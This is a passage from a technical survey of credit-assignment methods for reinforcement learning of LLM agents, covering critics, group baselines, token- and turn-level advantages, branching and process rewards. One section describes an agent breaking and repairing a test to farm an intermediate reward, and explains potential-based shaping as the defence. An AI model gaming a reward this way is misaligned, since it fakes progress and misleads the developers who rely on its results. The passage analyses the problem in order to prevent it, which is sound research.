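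An untrained critic explains at most part of the text-only result, because SAO fell behind GRPO only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. *Li²SAO* suggests that a critic adds little within a single written solution but can separate a good plan from a later mistake when tool calls divide an attempt into turns. This is plausible, but the final gaps of 1.7 and 1.4 points are small for 90 problems. GRPO and SAO also used different clipping, so the critic was not the only difference between them.

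The version in the last row avoids pretraining by starting with groups of eight attempts per task. The policy learns from group advantages while the critic learns to predict which attempts will beat their group's average. Once the critic can do this reliably, training switches permanently to one attempt per task. The switch came at step 142 with text and step 137 with Python. This version had the highest score in every column.

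Using a critic also saved time. On eight GPUs divided equally between training and generation, the Python runs took 48.7 hours with GRPO, 35.5 with SAO and 33.1 with the combined method. Giving GRPO two more GPUs for generation reduced its time to 39.6 hours. GRPO's Python attempts were not the longest by the end of training, so longer outputs do not explain the delay. Waiting for groups took longer than training the critic. Wei and colleagues excluded idle time from their GPU-hour estimates, so a critic may save more GPU time in practice than they estimated.

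### Critics with privileged information

Developers can make a critic more accurate by giving it information that the policy lacks, such as the reference patch in the coding task. Suppose an ordinary critic predicts 0.4 whether the policy edits the right file or the wrong one, because its input doesn't show which file needs the fix. A critic given the patch can predict 0.6 after the right edit and 0.2 after the wrong one. With λ = 1, this reduces the mean squared weight on the tokens after the edit from 0.24 to 0.20.

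As with any baseline, giving the critic extra information adds no bias at λ = 1 if that information is independent of the token being weighted, given the history so far. The reference patch meets this condition, as do the other attempts in a group and their rewards, but the result of the agent's own final test run does not.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared privileged and ordinary critics in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, using λ = 1 throughout. The privileged critic led to higher rewards in all four. It also beat the group mean in all three experiments that tested it, while the ordinary critic beat it only on the Reasoning Gym puzzles. In CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs, the privileged critic received only the other three attempts and their rewards, so the approach can work without a reference solution.

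The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn and the critic was given the solved grid. A critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be solved. Similarly, a critic for a coding agent may have to work out the fix before it can judge a partial one.

Wei and colleagues found much less benefit in mathematics. At the last token, a critic given the reference answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the trained models' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, and by the last token the model has few choices left that a better prediction could help train. Privileged information is probably most useful when it improves predictions early in an attempt.

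Venkatraman and colleagues measured rewards during training, with two or three runs per method, and did not give the methods equal compute. On Sudoku, runs with a critic used six machines, while those with the group mean used four. On Reasoning Gym, the critic increased the number of machines from two to four. The results show that better information improves a critic, but they do not show that using one justified the extra machines.

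### Mixing a critic with a group baseline

Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines instead of choosing one:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{RLOO}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

At ρ = 0, this is the RLOO baseline, and at ρ = 1 it is the critic's prediction. After each batch, TETHER finds the value of ρ that would have best predicted the observed rewards and averages it with earlier values. To avoid bias, it uses the result only for the next batch.

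Combining a critic's prediction with an RLOO baseline can be more accurate than using either alone. For the coding task, an RLOO baseline from three other attempts has a mean squared error of 0.0625 as an estimate of the 25% success rate. If the critic's prediction at the start has an equally large but independent error, averaging the two halves the mean squared error to about 0.031.

TETHER gave higher rewards than an ordinary critic in all four experiments. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal mathematics proofs, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku. TETHER relied most on the critic in Sudoku, even though training with the critic alone had worked worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic became useful later in training but did lasting damage when the policy relied on it from the start.

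TETHER and the combined method in *Li²SAO* both rely on a group at first and use the critic more as it improves. Li²SAO eventually stops using groups, which removes the waiting. TETHER improves the baseline but always needs groups, so it does not make asynchronous training faster.

### A comparison across eight environments

In a broader but less precise check, Liu and colleagues used the GEM library to compare GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE in eight environments, treating each turn as one action. They also tested ReBN, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average return of all turns in the batch from each turn's return and divides the result by the standard deviation.

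GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn puzzles but fell behind in multi-turn games with rewards at each turn, such as number guessing and Sudoku. PPO reached the highest reward in the long Sudoku game but did poorly in Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues attribute the Minesweeper result to the difficulty of training an accurate critic. ReBN was competitive across the environments without a critic or groups.

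Each turn in these games has its own reward, so returns differ between turns, and ReBN can use those differences without a critic. In a coding task with a single final reward and no discount, ReBN gives every turn in an attempt the same weight. Its success in the games therefore does not show that a coding agent can be trained without a critic. The differences between methods were also smaller in the question-answering and mathematics environments, where rewards were sparser.

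### What developers of large models use

Published recipes for large models mostly use group baselines. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1 and kept it for V3.2, whose training included agent tasks. The Qwen team developed GSPO, which changes the probability ratios but still compares attempts in a group. The team credits GSPO with improvements to its Qwen3 models. MiniMax-M1's CISPO changes the clipping and also keeps group advantages. Kimi K2 subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward, and INTELLECT-3 combines group advantages with token masking like that in Wei and colleagues' shared objective.

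The GLM models are the main exception. GLM-5 used GRPO for its reasoning training, but Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters (40 billion active per token). This shows that a critic is workable at that scale, but they publish no comparison with GRPO on the large model, so its benefit there is unknown.

Judging by the coding task, a critic's effect on exploration seems a weak reason to prefer a group baseline. The Kimi k1.5 technical report argues that a critic might discourage useful exploration, because it would penalize a mistake even when the model goes on to recover and learns how to do so. But averaged over many attempts, the wrong edit gets a weight 0.4 lower than the right one with either an exact critic or a constant baseline. Both methods therefore discourage the mistake and can reinforce the recovery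 that follows it.

The popularity of group baselines is only limited evidence that they work better than critics. They are also simpler to build, and developers who can run very large batches may gain little from a critic. Apart from DeepSeek's small-scale test of PPO, these recipes don't show much about how a well-trained critic would have performed. For closed models, even the method is often unknown. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions reinforcement learning but does not name an advantage estimator.

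## Should credit go to tokens or to turns?

A critic can predict value before every token or only before every turn. With γ and λ both at one, the choice affects only the baseline, because either version subtracts a prediction from the same final reward. The choice matters more when training bootstraps, because the unit then determines which predictions enter the estimate and how quickly the reward's weight decays. Experiments on agents have produced conflicting results about which unit works better, and most of them also change something besides the unit.

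### Tool outputs in token-level GAE

If the code runs GAE over a coding agent's whole context, a test log contributes one TD error per token. These errors measure changes in the critic's prediction over the log, where the agent made no choices. The log also reduces the weight of everything after it in the advantages of earlier tokens, to 0.7% for a log of 5,000 tokens at λ = 0.999. The loss mask does not prevent this, because it removes the log's loss terms but does not change those advantages.

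In SAO, Hou and colleagues treat the tool output as part of the environment's response to the turn. After the model writes the last token of turn i, the environment appends its output, and the model's next choice is the first token of turn i + 1. If turn i has N tokens, the estimator links those two positions directly:

$$\delta_{i,N} = r_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1,1}) - V(s_{i,N}), \qquad \hat A_{i,N} = \delta_{i,N} + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{i+1,1}$$

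V(s_{i,N}) is the prediction just before the turn's last token, and V(s_{i+1,1}) is the prediction after the tool output. Within a turn, GAE works as usual. With an exact critic, the TD error still averages to the advantage, even if the tool output is random. When γ = λ = 1, skipping the tool output makes no difference, because the skipped predictions would have canceled.

As a side effect, any change in the critic's prediction caused by a tool output is assigned to a single token. Suppose the agent edits the wrong file, but the critic's prediction stays at 0.4 until a test log lowers it to 0.2. The TD error of −0.2 goes to the last token of the test command, which may be a closing bracket. GAE passes much of this error back to the edit only if λ is very close to one. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places earlier receives 0.6% of it.

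### One advantage per turn

Turn-level GAE uses only the predictions made before each turn. For turn k,

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad \hat A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}$$

Every token in the turn gets the same advantage. The reward's weight decays once per turn, however many tokens the turn contains.

When γ = 1, the token-level TD errors within a turn add up to the turn's TD error, because the critic's predictions inside the turn cancel (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). Critic errors in the middle of a turn therefore don't affect turn-level GAE.

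Suppose the agent has read the failing test and writes a turn of 260 tokens that names a file to edit. With an exact critic and λ = 0, turn-level GAE gives all 260 tokens a weight of +0.20 for the right file and −0.20 for the wrong one. Token-level GAE gives that weight only to the tokens that settle the choice. The gap between the two files is 0.4 under both methods, so the methods differ only in noise. A token that does not affect the outcome has a mean squared weight of 0.04 with turn-level credit and zero with token-level credit. At λ = 1, if that token came before the file name, its mean squared weight would be 0.24 under either method. A turn-level method that bootstraps can therefore be less noisy than a token-level method that does not.

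Ren and colleagues also measured where a critic's predictions change. In 2,048 attempts of about eight turns each, all from one search-agent run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in predictions within an attempt. This is plausible, since search results bring new information. But the measurement covers only one critic, whose predictions may miss important choices inside a turn.

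### Why Turn-PPO and SAO disagree

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared assigning credit to tokens with assigning it to turns on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and model | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 |
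| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-level credit did better in every row, though only the Sokoban gaps are large. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that value estimation is harder for a token-level critic, because the context usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole tool output.

Hou and colleagues found the opposite. After 400 training steps on mathematics with Python, token-level SAO scored 89.8% on AIME 2025. Two turn-level versions scored 87.3% and 85.8%. On BeyondAIME, the scores were 66.8% for tokens and 62.8% and 60.5% for turns. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

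| | Turn-PPO | SAO's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 30 billion |
| Tasks | Shopping and a puzzle | Mathematics with Python |
| λ for tokens | 1 | Length rule, α = 1.5 |
| λ for turns | 0.9, with γ = 0.99 | Same rule, counting turns |
| Critic's starting point | Language model with a new output layer | Large-scale pretraining on rewards |
| Value of a turn | Prediction before the response | Predictions from the response itself |

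Turn-PPO's comparison changes more than the unit of credit. Only the turn-level version bootstraps. Li, Zhou and colleagues say γ and λ must both be exactly one at the token level, but the experiments with λ just below one suggest that λ need not be. Turn-PPO also clips whole turns. The probability ratio of a 260-token turn exceeds 1.2 once the log ratio averages more than about 0.0007 per token, so this removes many more updates than clipping each token separately. That could stabilize training regardless of the unit of credit.

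SAO's comparison has a different problem, which is that both of its turn-level baselines depend on the action they help to weight. One baseline is the critic's prediction at the turn's last token, and the other is the average of its predictions over all the turn's tokens. Suppose an exact critic predicts 0.2 at the end of a turn that edits the wrong file and 0.6 at the end of one that edits the right file. The agent then passes 20% of the time after the wrong edit and 60% after the right one, so with the last-token baseline the average advantages are 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The gap that should train the choice has disappeared. If the file name comes halfway through the turn, averaging the predictions preserves half the gap.

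SAO's critic was not exact in practice, and both turn-level versions still improved on the starting model's 80.4%. The flawed baseline cannot fully explain the results, because the averaging version should be less affected by it but scored lower. However, the experiment did not test turn-level GAE as Turn-PPO defines it, and the 2.5-point gap on AIME is less than one problem out of 30.

Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. A WebShop turn is a short thought and one click, so it contains few separate decisions to credit. A turn in a mathematics attempt can contain a long derivation with several decisions, and giving them all the same advantage loses more information.

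*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two, using skip-observation GAE for the token-level version and training each method for 150 updates. Turn-level credit scored 78.1% against 35.4% for token-level credit on Sokoban with sparse rewards, and 50.7% against 40.6% on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. On WebShop, token-level credit did slightly better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

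Another of their WebShop experiments suggests that the ranking depends on how the critic learns. The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Advantage given to the policy | Critic trained on both units | Critic trained on that unit only |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn-level | 59.8% | 68.0% |

Assigning credit to tokens works better than assigning it to turns in one column but worse in the other, even though the model and task are the same. Each cell comes from one training run, so some of the reversal may be chance.

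### Combining the two units

Chen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same combination in October 2026. The turn-level advantage sets the average weight for the turn, and the token-level advantages adjust individual tokens around it:

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\right)$$

The bar denotes the average over the turn's tokens, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Subtracting that average raised the success rate in the WebShop experiment to 72.8%, from 55.0% when the two advantages were added directly.

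In VETTA, the token-level γ and λ are both one, so each token's advantage is R − V. Subtracting the turn's average advantage cancels R and leaves the turn's average prediction minus the prediction before that token. If a wrong file name halfway through a turn lowers an exact prediction from 0.4 to 0.2, the average prediction is 0.3, and the file name gets an adjustment of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The right file name would get +0.1. These adjustments have the right sign, but they come entirely from the critic, so a wrong critic would bias them even though λ is one.

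Ren and colleagues removed the token-level adjustment from their method and tested it on search tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model. This version scored 41.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, compared with 40.9% for token-level PPO and 43.8% for SAO, which also assigns credit to tokens. The full method scored 48.1%, and replacing only its turn-level probability ratios with token-level ones lowered that to 45.7%. The choice of ratio therefore made a larger difference (2.4 points) than the choice between turn-level credit and ordinary PPO (0.9 points). These are single runs evaluated at their best checkpoints, so the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence that turn-level credit helps.

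Neither unit is consistently better in this evidence. Turn-level credit looks safer when turns are short and the critic is weak, but long turns probably need credit that differs between tokens. The turn-level settings may also need to change for longer attempts. With Turn-PPO's γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the share of the final reward that the first turn receives directly falls from 35% in a ten-turn attempt to less than 0.1% in a 62-turn attempt.

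### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

A method can also estimate the value of a turn's starting point without a critic, by averaging the rewards of attempts that passed through it. GiGPO, which *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced, runs a group of attempts at one task and collects all the turns that start from the same state. For each turn, it computes

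$$A_t = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega\,\frac{G_t - \bar G(s_t)}{\sigma(s_t)}$$

The first term is the usual group advantage. G is the discounted return from that turn, the mean and standard deviation cover all turns that start from the same state, and ω is a fixed weight. In a WebShop example, three attempts reach the same results page. One opens the first item, another opens the second item, and the third goes to the next page. GiGPO ranks the three actions in that order, using only the final rewards.

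Suppose three of four attempts at the coding task read the failing test and reach the same state. One of the three passes, and the fourth attempt guesses and fails. If we ignore the discount and the division by σ, the average return from that state is 1/3. The edit in the passing attempt gets +0.67 from the second term, and the other two edits get −0.33 each, even if one of them changed the right file.

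So without a discount, matching states only improves the baseline. It roughly approximates a critic at λ = 1, where even an exact critic reduced the noise in the coding task by only about a tenth. GiGPO's larger gains elsewhere may come partly from its discount, which favors actions that finish sooner from the same state.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the advantages themselves. When several attempts take the same action from the same state and get the same result, that step receives the mean of their group advantages. Other steps keep the advantage of their own attempt. If a passing and a failing attempt make the same mistake, the mistake gets the average of their advantages, while the recovery that only the passing attempt made keeps its full positive advantage. When the full contexts and tokens are identical, this averaging doesn't change the first update, because GRPO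 already combines the weights on shared openings. SALT makes a difference when it merges steps whose contexts differ. By default, it treats two states as the same if the last three actions and observations match.

All these methods depend on states recurring. A household simulator has a limited number of rooms and an online shop has a limited number of pages, and agents often revisit them. Coding attempts rarely share a full context for long. If a state occurs only once, the average return for that state equals its single return, so GiGPO's second term is zero and only the ordinary group advantage remains.

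A looser definition of "the same state" produces more matches but also more mistakes. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GiGPO needs a function that decides whether two states are equivalent. For a coding agent, an obvious choice is to compare the contents of the repository. But two agents can have identical files and different chances of passing, say 0.4 for one that has read the failing test and 0.1 for one that hasn't. Using one average for both mainly makes the baseline less accurate. Averaging their advantages, as SALT does, can also move credit between situations that only look alike.

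*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later methods that try to improve the matching. HGPO groups steps by how much history they share, and BiPACE groups them by behavior instead of surface text. The paper's own method, GACA, keeps GiGPO's matching but varies the weight given to the comparison at each state. The weight increases as the probability the model assigned to its response decreases, relative to the rest of the attempt.

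### Scores and sampling budgets

The published gains are large, but only some of the comparisons used the same number of attempts for both methods. The table shows percentage success rates on WebShop and ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks.

| Comparison | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, then with SALT (7B) | 72.5 → 77.8 | 72.4 → 76.2 | Equal, three training runs |
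| RLOO, then with SALT (7B) | 79.3 → 87.3 | 76.8 → 75.2 | Equal, three training runs |
| Group credit only, then half state credit (1.5B) | 85.9 → 93.1 | not tested | Equal, one run each |
| HGPO, then GACA (1.5B) | 94.9 → 96.9 | 78.1 → 81.0 | Not matched |

SALT's results are the most reliable because all the methods used the same settings, including a group size of eight. SALT improved three of the four scores at this model size. States in AppWorld are free text, so SALT has to match them by the similarity of their embeddings. Adding it to GRPO there raised task completion from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test set, but by only half a percentage point on the harder one.

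The third row comes from a controlled experiment with GACA's code. The state comparison alone scored 84.6%, slightly worse than the group advantage alone, so the benefit came from combining them. GACA's adaptive mixture reached 96.9% under the same conditions. Randomly reassigning its weights among the turns of each attempt lowered the score to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get more state credit.

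GACA's lead over HGPO in the last row is much weaker evidence. The 96.9% is GACA's best validation result in a run of 300 updates, reached at update 275. The same run scored 92.2% at update 150. The HGPO scores come from another paper, which used a different version of the training framework and allowed twice as many steps on WebShop.

Such differences can be as large as the effect of a method. GRPO scored 72.8% on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the original GiGPO experiments and 81.8% in SALT's. GiGPO's score rose from 86.7% to 93.3% in the updated framework used for HGPO.

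Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and GiGPO on other tasks, with 150 updates each. On Sokoban with sparse rewards, GiGPO reached 63.8% success, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. With dense rewards, it did worse than GRPO, at 47.7% compared with 60.9%. On ScienceWorld, GiGPO was two points ahead. Matching states evidently helps in some environments, but these results give little reason to expect the same gains in software engineering.

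### Branching from the middle of an attempt

If a state does not recur by chance, a developer can return to it deliberately. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of an intermediate state by sampling K fresh continuations from it and averaging their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K} R_m$$

The advantage of a turn is then the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. This is unbiased because it uses no critic, but it is noisy when K is small. With nine continuations sampled from just before the wrong edit and nine from just after it, the standard error of the advantage is 0.21, about as large as the true advantage of −0.20.

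The extra computation is a greater obstacle. Evaluating every later turn of a 62-turn attempt with nine continuations each takes about 17,000 extra turns, about as many as in 275 complete attempts. For a given K, the number of extra turns grows with the square of the attempt's length. In 275 ordinary attempts at the coding task, the agent would make the wrong edit about 69 times, enough to measure the edit's advantage to within about 0.05 with an exact baseline. Branching is more useful for a decision that rarely recurs, and it would take much less computation if a developer could identify the few turns worth evaluating.

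*ProAct* (2026) reduces computation by finishing the attempts with a fast random policy instead of the language model. Random play can still distinguish good positions from bad ones in a simple game, but in a coding task, random commands would almost never fix the bug, so nearly every state would have an estimated value of zero.

Tree methods also train on the branches. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which starts M attempts per task and then, in each of L rounds, picks N random turns in each attempt's tree and continues from each one. This yields M(LN + 1) attempts, or eight when M = 2, L = 1 and N = 3. If the branches start halfway through on average, all eight together take as many tokens as five complete attempts. The paper rightly compares methods at the same expected budget of tokens and tool calls. But the eight attempts contain only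 two independent openings, so they provide more information about late decisions than early ones.

Other methods choose branch points more selectively. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) favors informative turns and describes earlier methods that branch where the model is uncertain. *SIPO* (2026) describes a sampler that gives priority to surprising steps but penalizes those that already have several alternatives.

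Selective branching can distort the averages. Suppose a tree contains one edit to the right file and one to the wrong file, and the method adds three more continuations after the right edit. The five attempts pass 52% of the time on average, although the value after reading the test is 40%. Averaging within each edit first and then across the two edits avoids this error.

TEMPO, a method from Tran and colleagues, builds a tree without extra sampling. It finds the openings that answers in an ordinary group happen to share and adds the change in average reward at each fork to the group advantage. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 87.0% on the MATH benchmark with TEMPO, compared with 82.4% with GRPO. However, once an answer has split from all the others, its estimated value is its own reward, so the token where it split off gets the credit or blame for everything that follows. In a long coding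 attempt, that token may be in the first sentence.

### Restoring the sandbox

Branching is easiest when the state is only text, because the model can continue from the same opening and reuse the stored computation for it. Yang and colleagues report that this reuse cuts inference compute by up to 43% in one tree method, TreePO.

A coding agent also changes files, installs packages and starts processes. Suppose a branch begins after turn 20, but the sandbox (the isolated machine the agent works on) has a fresh copy of the repository. The context includes the agent's earlier fix to a function, while the file still contains the bug. The continuation may then fail for a reason unrelated to turn 20. Zhang notes that feeding the text back in does not restore the environment, and may not even reproduce the model's exact internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to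 measure how much their results vary.

Replaying every command from the start can rebuild the sandbox, but it takes time and may give a different result. Saving the files with Git is faster, but it does not capture running processes. *Planarian* (2026) instead saves and copies the whole sandbox, which made tree search possible on system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench. The agent's model calls were slow enough to hide most of the overhead, even with a simpler method that saved a full snapshot each time.

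Training puts heavier demands on sandbox copying than a single search does. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning copies sandboxes at every training step, so slow copying limits how many attempts the agent can make. Tree methods also need copies from arbitrary points partway through an attempt. Restoring a snapshot resets only the sandbox, so it does not undo an email the agent has sent or a record it has changed on an outside service.

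## Where can evidence about intermediate steps come from?

Branching from a restored sandbox measures a turn's effect directly, but it takes many extra attempts. Other methods use less compute because they draw evidence from attempts the agent has already made. They can rerun the task's checks after every turn, track how predictable the correct answer has become, give the model the result and have it reassess its actions, or compare each turn with a written list of criteria. A reward for an intermediate step is called a process reward, and it is useful to the extent that it tracks the agent's chance of success.

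### Rerunning the checks after every turn

ProCredit, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses the checks that already decide whether an attempt passes. After each turn, it runs those checks on the current state and records the fraction that pass, Φ. It counts only checks that fail at the start, so progress begins at zero. The turn's reward is the change in progress, scaled by a constant c, which is 0.5 in the experiments:

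$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

A turn that undoes earlier progress gets a negative reward, and a query that changes nothing gets zero. With no discount, the return from turn t is the outcome reward plus the progress still to come:

$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

ProCredit adds two advantages. The first is the attempt's total score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. The second is the return from each turn minus the average return over all turns in the group.

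Suppose four hidden tests fail at the start of the coding task, and both attempts in a group of two fail the task. One agent guesses at an edit and fixes nothing. The other reads a failing test, edits the right file and gets three of the four tests to pass, then stops. GRPO would give every turn a weight of zero.

| Turn | Tests fixed so far | Progress reward | Return from this turn | Total advantage |
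|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at an edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Reads the failing test | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | +1.23 |
| Edits the right file | 3 | +0.375 | 0.375 | +1.23 |
| Stops | 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.85 |

Reading the test doesn't change the result of any check, but it gets as much credit as the edit because it comes before the progress. Stopping gets 0.375 less, but its weight is still positive, even though the attempt failed because the agent stopped too soon. As with a mild discount, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The attempts' total scores would become −1 and +1 even if the better one had fixed only one test.

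### Results on AppWorld

Ma and colleagues trained agents on 90 AppWorld tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 50 turns per attempt. They tested them on 168 normal tasks and 417 harder ones, some of which involve apps absent from training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The method in the second row adds final progress to each attempt's score but gives every turn the same credit.

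| Method | Normal, 4B | Normal, 9B | Normal, 35B | Harder, 4B | Harder, 9B | Harder, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| GRPO with final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

Adding final progress to the score helped in four of the six columns and hurt in the other two. Crediting progress to the turns that led to it beat that version in all six, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Spreading each turn's reward over its tokens did not help further, and at 4B it scored 63.2% on the normal tasks, below GRPO.

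ProCredit's gain over the second row may come mainly from lower noise, because each turn's return leaves out progress made before that turn. But ProCredit also adds its turn-level term to the group comparison without dividing that term by the standard deviation, so the weights also differ in size and in their balance between tasks.

The lead over the best outcome-only method shrank as models grew, from 4.1 points at 4B to 1.2 at 9B and 0.2 at 35B on the normal tasks. Even the 4B lead is somewhat uncertain, because DAPO, the best competing method at that size, varied by 5.6 points between runs. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so measuring progress adds less information. At 4B, attempts differed measurably in progress in 55% of the groups where every attempt failed. They expect larger models to benefit again on harder tasks, which is plausible but untested.

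ProCredit also performed best on a separate set of development tasks when each method had six hours of training on four GPUs. The 4B agents completed 70.4% of these tasks with ProCredit, 64.6% with final progress in the score and 62.0% with GRPO. Success on the training tasks was similar for all three, so the benefit appeared mainly on new tasks.

In a second environment, ToolSandbox, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points. The evaluation used only 21 tasks, so each lead is smaller than one task's share of the score.

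ProCredit needs tasks with several checks that the agent passes at different times. If a bug has one failing test, or all the tests start passing on the last turn, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit. ProCredit also ignores checks that pass at the start, so an edit that fixes three tests and breaks thirty others shows the same progress as one that fixes the same three and breaks none. Only the final outcome reward can distinguish them. Rerunning a two-minute test suite after every turn would add two hours to a sixty-turn attempt, unless the tests ran on copies of the sandbox while the agent continued.

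### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

An intermediate reward can teach the agent to collect that reward instead of finishing the task. Suppose the coding agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can break the test and repair it again in two turns, so in 60 turns it can earn 3, three times the reward for fixing the bug.

Rewarding the change in progress prevents this, because breaking the test then costs 0.1 and each cycle earns nothing. This is the idea behind potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

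$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, the added rewards telescope to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, they add the same total, −Φ(s₁), to every attempt at a task, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The values in the coding task can serve as a potential. In the attempt that recovers from a wrong edit, the potential goes from 0.25 to 0.40, then to 0.20, and ends at 0. The added rewards are +0.15, −0.20 and −0.20, which sum to −0.25. In an attempt that guesses, the potential goes from 0.25 to 0.10 to 0, and the added rewards also sum to −0.25.

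With full undiscounted returns, this kind of shaping is equivalent to a baseline. From any state s onward, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s), so the return becomes R − Φ(s). This is the GAE formula with γ = λ = 1 and the potential in place of the critic. Shaping can then reduce noise in the gradient estimate without changing the expected gradient.

Ma and colleagues deliberately break this rule in ProCredit, because if the potential were zero at the end, every attempt in a failing group would again have the same total score. They keep the final progress in the score and prove that every success still scores at least 1 more than any failure. They also prove that the best policies stay the same if some policy can complete the task every time.

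That condition matters when the agent cannot reach certain success. Suppose one strategy passes 30% of the time and otherwise fixes nothing, while another passes 20% of the time and otherwise fixes 80% of the failing tests. With c = 0.5, their average scores are

$$0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.62$$

If these were the only strategies available, training would favor the one that passes less often. A smaller c would reduce this effect but also shrink the turn-level rewards.

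### The probability of the correct answer

A search agent has no test suite to rerun halfway through, but the developer usually knows the correct answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by how easily a frozen copy of the starting model could produce that answer from the transcript so far. After each tool output, they compute the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, change its sign and add a small constant. The result, d, is a gap that shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable. The credit for a turn is

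$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 receives a credit of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 receives 0.02. These credits telescope, so their total depends only on the first and last gaps, and extra searches cannot increase it.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, using weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If the search has a credit of 0 and opening the page has a credit of 0.69, the search receives about 0.23 from the next turn. TRACE then adds the averaged credit to the GRPO advantage and gives turns near the end of the attempt an extra share of the outcome.

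Tao and colleagues trained search agents on synthetic questions that take several documents to answer, with up to 60 tool turns per attempt. The table shows their percentage scores on four benchmarks of difficult research questions.

| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, TRACE | 30B, GRPO | 30B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| BrowseComp | 5.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
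| GAIA | 38.8 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 44.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 |

TRACE scored higher in all eight comparisons. On BrowseComp-Plus at 30B, GSPO beat GRPO with a score of 39.7%, but TRACE scored 2.9 points higher than GSPO. The scores have no error bars, and each ablation was run only once. In the ablations on BrowseComp-Plus at 4B, using the raw change in log-probability scored 32.4%, compared with 35.5% for the log ratio. Looking too many turns ahead lowered the score to 28.9%, which is below GRPO's.

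Telescoping protects TRACE less than it protects a method that sums rewards over the rest of the attempt. TRACE uses each turn's local credit directly as part of its advantage, much as GAE does at a low λ, but with the frozen model replacing the critic. If that model's estimate for a turn is wrong, the error goes into the update. For instance, an agent that types a lucky guess into a search box may make the answer more predictable without finding any evidence for it.

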